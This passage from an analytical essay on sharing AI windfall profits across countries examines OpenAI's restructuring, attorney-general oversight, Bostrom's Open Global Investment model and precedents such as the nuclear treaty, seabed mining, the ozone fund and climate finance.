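O'Keefe and colleagues expect foreign objections after a seizure. Those objections would matter to a government that still needed other countries' chips, markets or military bases, but much less to one with a decisive lead in AI. The windfall would also be largest when a government had such a lead.

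Holding the money in several countries protects it once it has left its home country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing host countries that respect contracts, can defend themselves and are unlikely to act together. The last condition is hard to meet. In 2022, the United States and its allies together froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, although Russia had spread them across several countries. A distributor with trusts in New York, London and Tokyo might be less protected than it appeared.

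### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI has already replaced a promise that resembled a windfall clause. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on returns and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and the warrant for more shares. The Foundation gains much earlier than it would have under the caps, but loses most of its claim on an extreme windfall.

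The table compares the two arrangements in a simplified case where the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit would have received everything above that. The real caps applied to each investor separately.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
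| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The table leaves out the warrant, which could raise the last column. In the $5 trillion case, the Foundation would need to own 80% of the company to do as well as it would have under the caps.

The exchange was not necessarily bad for the nonprofit. If the company would end up worth either $1 trillion or $5 trillion, the caps would be worth more on average than the shares only if the higher value had more than about a 9% chance. A cautious charity might prefer the shares even if the chance were higher. But the nonprofit gave up the larger payout at very high valuations, which is what a windfall clause is meant to secure, and OpenAI changed the terms years before it could have owed anything.

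The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, or protection against AI's risks. That is about a fifth of its stake's $130 billion value at the restructuring. If the company were worth $1 trillion and the Foundation still held 26%, the stake would be worth $260 billion, though that percentage falls whenever the company sells new shares to other investors. Most of this wealth is in one company's stock, so the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow or wait for dividends before it can spend much of it.

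Other parties negotiated for themselves, but humanity, the nonprofit's intended beneficiary, had to rely on two state attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, for example, gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing but kept rights to some of OpenAI's research and obtained a contract for another $250 billion of cloud services.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

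OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024, hired an investment bank to advise her and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. The two attorneys general had influence because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, and it did not want them to object.

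Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most of her conditions concern safety and control. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. She also tried to get the nonprofit a fair price, but her published conditions include no minimum payout.

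The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a weakening of its special voting shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. Senior company officials must be available to meet his office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

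But the 21 days' notice does not give the attorney general a veto. If the nonprofit's board chose to give up its controlling shares, the attorney general would have to find legal grounds to stop it. The notice requirement does not cover the size of the Foundation's 26% stake, how much it spends or which countries benefit. Bonta signed the agreement on behalf of the people of California, and foreign governments have no rights under it. The Foundation could spend nothing in Africa or Asia for twenty years without breaking the agreement.

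One term could still help people abroad. If the Foundation reasonably needs OpenAI's models, research or staff for its mission, the company has to provide them for free, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it needs. The Foundation could use this right to supply poorer countries with AI, subject to export controls, but nobody outside the Foundation can require it to do so.

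The arrangement also depends on the nonprofit's board being willing to oppose the company. The critic Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The new rules require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company could also serve on its board.

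### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They could start giving well before the company earned a windfall, but recipients abroad have no contract to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two earlier pledges, one binding and one not. The Giving Pledge asks billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth but is not binding. Founders Pledge binds entrepreneurs to give a chosen percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. A binding pledge to a distributor abroad would be more useful to foreign recipients than a larger promise that the founders could redirect.

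In February 2026 Anthropic also removed a promise to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Keeping that promise would have slowed the company while its competitors continued. The reversal is therefore fairly strong evidence that a company would drop any pledge that slowed it down in a race, including a large claim on profits it wanted to spend on chips. It is weaker evidence that the founders would not give away their own shares, because doing so would not take computing power from the company.

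### Paying in advance

The 1% payments below the windfall level would give the company and the distributor some practice, but would do little to ensure that the company pays a bill two hundred times larger.

Shares are stronger protection because a distributor that already owns them does not depend on the company deciding later to donate. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a "Sovereign Automation Fund", which would buy shares in AI companies and give people dividends and votes. A company might resist such a fund less as it grew richer, because the fund would have owned shares from the beginning. But buying the shares would be extremely expensive. Company boards often use a "poison pill" to stop a buyer from acquiring more than 10% to 15% of the shares, and Alphabet's ownership structure would make it impossible to buy a meaningful voting stake. A company could avoid these problems by giving the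 shares away, but it would then lose the main attraction of a windfall clause, the low cost of signing.

Ownership also leaves room for evasion. The company might pay no dividends, issue new shares that reduce the distributor's percentage, or sell technology cheaply to a business owned by its founders. The distributor would need protection against dilution and some right to challenge deals with insiders. The non-voting shares suggested in 2020 would give it little influence over these decisions.

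A state could also keep its shares after leaving a shared project. To prevent this, an independent trustee could hold the shares, pay the income to members and stop paying any member that defected. For a state that would gain $100 billion by defecting, raising the yearly chance that the payer keeps paying from 80% to 99% would cut the payment needed from $32 billion to about $6.3 billion a year. If the trustee earned 5% a year, it would need about $127 billion in assets to pay that one state indefinitely, which is nearly the entire value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in October 2025.

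The trustee would protect loyal members if the company later decided not to pay, but not if the share price fell or a government controlled the trustee. Members could reduce the risk of government control by choosing trustees in several countries and requiring most of them to agree before cutting off anyone's payments.

Recipient states could also sit on the distributor's board, where they could block a low settlement or an unfair finding that one of them had defected. They could copy some practical rights from California's agreement with OpenAI, including advance notice of major changes, regular meetings and outside experts at the company's expense. Board seats would give recipients better information and a say over money that arrives, but would not let them force the company to pay.

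### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which countries could own part of the leading AI companies instead of waiting for their donations. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Bostrom thinks property law is more reliable and quicker to use than an institution invented for AGI. He also writes that he is not very confident in the model and wants people to compare it with other options.

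His most detailed version involves a single American company. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20% for one country. The company might have three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The founders and other key parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares.

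These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a large investment might bring little control. If the three classes made up 90%, 9% and 1% of the shares, the owners of the last 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely.

The American government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom wants these promises in laws and treaties if possible. The company could place some data centres and intellectual property abroad, as oil and mining companies do when they work in risky countries. Wealthy and influential Americans would also own shares, which would give them a reason to defend the company against their government.

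The model improves on a later donation because foreign shareholders own their claims before anyone wins, they can sell them if they need money early, and courts have long experience of protecting them. But a country that buys $10 billion of shares has only exchanged cash for something worth about $10 billion. It has received no subsidy unless an outsider paid for the shares or the company sold them for less than they were worth.

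Owning shares gives a state a reason to stay only if leaving would reduce their value. If a state's defection would lower the company's share price by 20%, the state would need to own $500 billion of shares for its loss to match a $100 billion gain from defecting. It could also avoid the loss by selling its shares before it defected. A trustee could block the sale and take the shares if the state defected, but the state would then have a much weaker property right than an ordinary investor, and strong property rights are the main attraction of Bostrom's model.

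Bostrom does not expect the model to end competition. He thinks China or another capable rival might build its own AI even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to honor that stake, because the United States could still refuse to export the technology. He argues that rivals would have even stronger reasons to compete with an American government project or a closely held private company. If everyone came to see a race as extremely dangerous, a share of the profits might persuade a rival to step back.

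### A government that controls the computing power

Bostrom's hope that American shareholders would resist expropriation is plausible if the government threatens all shareholders equally, but less so if it takes shares only from foreigners. Suppose the company is worth $10 trillion and foreigners own 40%. If the government gave the foreigners' shares to the American owners, the Americans would be $4 trillion richer. They might still object because the government could rob them next, or because other countries would seize American property in return, but it would be in their immediate interest to accept.

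Less dramatic measures could have a similar effect. Bostrom lists powers that the American government already uses with defence companies. It can restrict foreign investors' voting rights and access to information, limit how much of a company they can own, and order a company to put government work first, sometimes at a controlled price. Foreign investors could keep all their shares and still lose much of the income and influence they had expected.

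To counter this, Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to American data centres. Each country would regularly send a signal, and the data centres would stop if too few signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six countries could stop the data centres by staying silent, but no smaller group could. The United States could not break its promise to all nine without risking a shutdown, but it could mistreat one or two if the others were unwilling to act.

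The keys would work only while the United States could not remove the mechanism, move the models or build new data centres without it. Partners would need inspectors to check all three. Using the keys would also stop everyone's profits, so a government might doubt that its partners would use them over one missed payment. Even if they did, stopping a data centre would not get the cheated countries their money.

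Data centres abroad give their host countries something to seize, and so some bargaining power. If a fifth of the company's computing power were in the Netherlands and Japan, Washington would lose it by breaking its promises to them. But to remain valuable, those data centres would need new chips, repairs and the latest models, most of which might still come from the United States. Data centres that could run more independently would protect their hosts better, but they would also be more useful to a host that wanted to start a rival project.

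## How earlier promises to share gains were kept

No company has yet owed money under a windfall clause, but governments have made comparable promises. They have offered nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, seabed profits to all humanity, compensation to poorer countries that stopped using ozone-destroying chemicals, and $100 billion a year to help developing countries deal with climate change.

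### Nuclear technology for states that gave up the bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Members that can help others obtain it must do so, but the treaty does not specify how much help they must give. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

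The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most widely available aid programme, called technical cooperation, which supports cancer treatment and crop research as well as nuclear power. In recent years the target for its main fund has been a little over €90 million a year, and about 150 countries and territories have received help. Split equally, that would be roughly €600,000 each. IAEA members can receive aid whether or not they belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so India, Pakistan and Israel qualify without having signed it. The more valuable benefits, such as reactors and fuel, come from deals between individual governments.

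It is hard to tell how much any of this influenced who joined. *The IAEA Solution* notes that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, and suggests civilian help was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, partly because it wanted to buy foreign reactors, but it did not start building its first nuclear power plant until 2022. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for reactor fuel, American money and security assurances. The fuel arrived, but Russia, which had given one of the assurances, later invaded.

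States had other reasons to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union bribed and threatened some of their clients into joining, and many countries relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Fear of sanctions may have mattered too, but reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, point out that the effect is hard to observe because a leader who expects sanctions may never start a weapons programme.

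North Korea is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have announced its withdrawal and then built a bomb. It joined in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor, but construction of that reactor never began. North Korea was already secretly building its own reactor, which it did not declare to the IAEA until 1992. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The United States contributed about $400 million, mostly for oil.

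The consortium building the reactors did not start main construction until 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, the consortium stopped work later that year, and the first nuclear test followed in 2006. North Korea faced little immediate penalty for leaving, since the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. Both sides had broken or delayed parts of the bargain, so it is unclear whether delivering the promised benefits on time would have kept North Korea in the treaty.

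### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

Some researchers think the payments made defection easier. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this with data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Fuhrmann also traced the connection in the histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

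*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) included the IAEA's own aid, which earlier studies had left out. It found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle (producing and processing reactor fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. If this is right, the IAEA, which inspects states for signs of a weapons programme, has also helped some of them prepare for one.

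Countries did not receive help at random in either study. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training first, so its intention might explain both the aid and the weapons programme. Four scholars replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has studied a much narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and found that it raises the risk. By contrast, Hymans (2011) argues, with Yugoslavia as the main case, that civil cooperation may often slow a developing country's progress towards a weapon.

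*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) presents the most detailed challenge. Miller counts power reactors instead of agreements because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started to build a reactor. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction had a 0.51% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller adjusts for this, their odds are 40% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

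Reactors did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight that had none. So few countries have tried that Miller's data could miss a moderate effect. Fuhrmann's finding covers a wider range of help, so it could also be correct even if power stations make little difference.

Miller argues that nuclear power is only weakly linked to nuclear weapons partly because a country with reactors has more to lose by building a bomb. When the article appeared, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which requires safeguards on exports. A country that built a bomb could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations. Foreign suppliers and inspectors also make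 a secret weapons programme easier to detect.

Imported nuclear fuel is like access to an AI model on a supplier's servers, while an enrichment plant is closer to capacity that improves a state's outside option. American governments treated the two differently. In the 1970s they tried to stop or restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and at least partly succeeded each time.

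### Seabed profits that nobody has received

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) is the closest parallel to a windfall clause, because it set out how to share the profits of deep-sea mining before there were any. It declared seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license miners, collect payments and share the money fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.

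A mining company would pay an annual fee of $1 million and then choose between two schemes. It could pay 5% of the value of its metals, rising to 12% after ten years. Or it could pay a smaller charge of 2%, later 4%, plus a share of its mining profits that rose with its return on investment:

| Slice of the annual return on investment | Authority's share until the miner recovers its development costs | Authority's share afterwards |
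|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Above 20% | 50% | 70% |

A company with a 25% return would have given up 41% of its mining profits at first and half of them later, on top of the smaller charge. These shares applied from the first dollar of profit, whereas the 2020 windfall clause exempts all but the largest profits.

The convention also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and leave half of it for the Enterprise or developing countries. The Authority could require miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and member states had to lend the Enterprise money or guarantee its loans for a first mine.

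The United States voted against the convention, largely because of these terms. It had already passed a law in 1980 to license American companies itself, and it made arrangements with Britain, France, West Germany and others to avoid overlapping claims. The countries with the best mining technology could therefore use a rival system. The American law included a small tax to fund a future contribution to international sharing, but the tax lapsed in 1990, before any commercial mining began.

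By late 1993 enough states had ratified the convention to bring it into force the following year, but almost all of them were developing countries. They faced the prospect of an Authority with little money and few miners. Expectations for the industry had fallen along with metal prices. In 1994 governments negotiated an agreement that removed the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also replaced the detailed payment schedule with a general requirement that payments be fair to both sides and similar to those for mining on land.

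The concessions brought in most of the countries that had stayed away. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The convention now has about 170 parties, though the US Senate has never approved it. So the promise lost much of its value before any payment was due, and the states with the best alternatives to joining did most to weaken it. A windfall clause could lose value in the same way if the leading developers refused to join until its rates were cut.

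By the end of 2025, no company had begun commercial mining under the Authority, and the Authority had distributed no mining profits. Its members had not finished the mining rules or agreed on how to share the proceeds. One proposal would put the money into a common fund instead of paying governments. Even a successful mine might not bring each country much money. If the Authority charged a 6% royalty on a mine that sold $2 billion of metal a year, it would collect $120 million a year, or about $700,000 for each of 170 members.

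Some smaller benefits have arrived. Companies that explore the seabed have to train people from developing countries, and in 2006 the Authority set up a fund for marine research with about $2.6 million left over from early applicants' fees.

The convention's second promise covers oil, gas and minerals from the outer continental shelf, more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state pays nothing for the first five years of production, then 1% of the value in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7%. This promise had also produced no payments by the end of 2025.

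The rival system has come back into use. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits under the 1980 law, and the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine part of the Pacific seabed without the Authority's approval. If the application succeeds, the Authority will have no claim on the profits.

### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without help. They planned to make millions of refrigerators, and using CFCs was the cheapest way to make them.

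In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning extra expenses such as converting a refrigerator factory to another chemical. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee, and decisions put to a vote need a majority of each group. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

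Richer members have contributed around $5 billion to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is a record $965 million. In one of its largest agreements, the fund promised China $150 million in 1999 to close its CFC factories. It released the money in yearly instalments as China reduced production.

The protocol also penalized states that stayed out. Members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea first expanded its CFC production, then joined in 1992 when it faced losing export markets. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the protocol, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

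China and India both asked for the money and joined soon after they got it, which is good evidence that it mattered to them. South Korea's decision suggests that trade restrictions mattered more than money to an exporter. Nobody can separate the two effects precisely, because the money and the restrictions began at nearly the same time and better substitutes were also becoming available.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were supposed to have stopped making it. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Researchers could detect the cheating by measuring the air, without entering a factory, but inspectors of AI projects cannot expect to detect violations from outside.

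Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a byproduct of making a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, so factories had a reason to produce more of it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Paying states according to their AI capability could likewise give them a reason to build more of it.

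### The $100 billion climate promise

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, developed countries set a goal of "mobilizing" $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They tied the goal to meaningful action to reduce emissions and to openness about that action, but set no conditions that an individual country had to meet to receive money. In 2015 they extended the goal to 2025. They never divided the sum among themselves, so no single government could be in default.

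Developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. According to the OECD, which tracks the money for the donors, the total was $52 billion in 2013, $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021. It passed the target two years late, in 2022, when it reached $116 billion. The total for 2020 to 2022 was still $11 billion less than the promise implied.

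The OECD total combines public grants, public loans, export credits and private investment that public money helped attract. Loans made up about 69% of the public finance in 2022 and grants 28%. Donors count a loan at its full value even though the borrower must repay it. Oxfam, which counts only the benefit to the borrower and discounts projects that are only partly about climate, estimates the true value for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. India's finance ministry made a similar complaint in 2015. The OECD had reported $57 billion a year for 2013 and 2014, but the ministry argued that donors had actually paid out only $2.2 billion of that through climate funds.

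Oxfam's method measures how much better off a payment leaves the recipient, which is what matters for a stabilizing transfer. A ten-year loan of $100 at 2% interest, repaid at the end, is worth only about $23 to a government that would otherwise borrow at 5%. If a promise of AI finance did not define what counted toward it, the payer could reduce its value in the same way without breaking the terms.

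In November 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, the sum many developing countries had wanted as the main goal. India's negotiator rejected the deal as an "optical illusion" minutes after its adoption. If prices rise by 2.5% a year from 2024, $300 billion in 2035 will be worth about $229 billion in 2024 money.

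The late payments did not drive recipients out of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Staying in is easy, because each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The money may have had more influence on what they promised to do. Well over a hundred countries made part of their first climate plans conditional on foreign support, so when the money didn't arrive, they had a reason to do less without leaving.

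### The five tests applied

| Test | Nuclear treaty | Seabed mining | Ozone fund | Climate finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the money come from outside what the members divide? | Partly: supplier states pay, but they are members | No: the mines themselves would pay | Partly: richer members pay | Partly: richer members pay, and recipients repay the loans |
| Is it large enough? | IAEA aid is small; reactors and fuel are worth more | Nothing paid from mining | Yes, because the extra costs were modest | Well below what recipients say they need |
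| Does it arrive before states decide? | Sometimes; Egypt and North Korea waited for years | No | Yes, while countries were changing their factories | Late |
| Does a defector lose it? | Fuel and reactors, often; IAEA aid does not depend on the treaty | Not settled for mining profits | Yes, and it also loses trade | Hardly |
| Does the payer pay? | Usually for aid, less reliably for reactors | Members cut the terms before payments were due | Mostly | Two years late, with a dispute over the amount |

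In the nuclear, ozone and climate cases, the main payers were members that valued other countries' restraint. None of these cases had a rich outsider like the one in Bachrach and colleagues' model.

The nuclear treaty most resembles a shared AI project in its stakes. In both, one technology has peaceful and military uses, and a state that gives up its own programme depends on others for protection. But a country can run a nuclear power station without coming close to a bomb, while the same AI model might improve both its economy and its armed forces. Suppliers can also track uranium fuel more easily than they can track copied software.

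Seabed mining resembles AI in the order of events, since states agreed on shares before there were any profits and the leading states then bargained those shares down. It is a poor guide to the size of an AI payment, because AI companies already have large revenues and seabed miners do not. Those revenues could allow an AI payment to arrive sooner, or make the leading companies less willing to promise one.

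The ozone fund did best on the five tests, but its task was much easier. No country wanted CFCs for their own sake, so the fund only had to pay for a switch to substitutes that did the same job. A state that gives up a frontier AI project may lose wealth and power that no substitute provides. The fund's record budget is about $320 million a year, while the group of middle powers discussed earlier would need $76 billion a year to stay in a shared project. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions are easier to copy, since the American-led group controls most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

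Climate finance comes closest to the scale an AI fund would need, and it depends on voters in rich countries who see little of the benefit. The United States, which many recipients had expected to pay the most, has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Most of the companies that might one day owe windfall payments are also based there.
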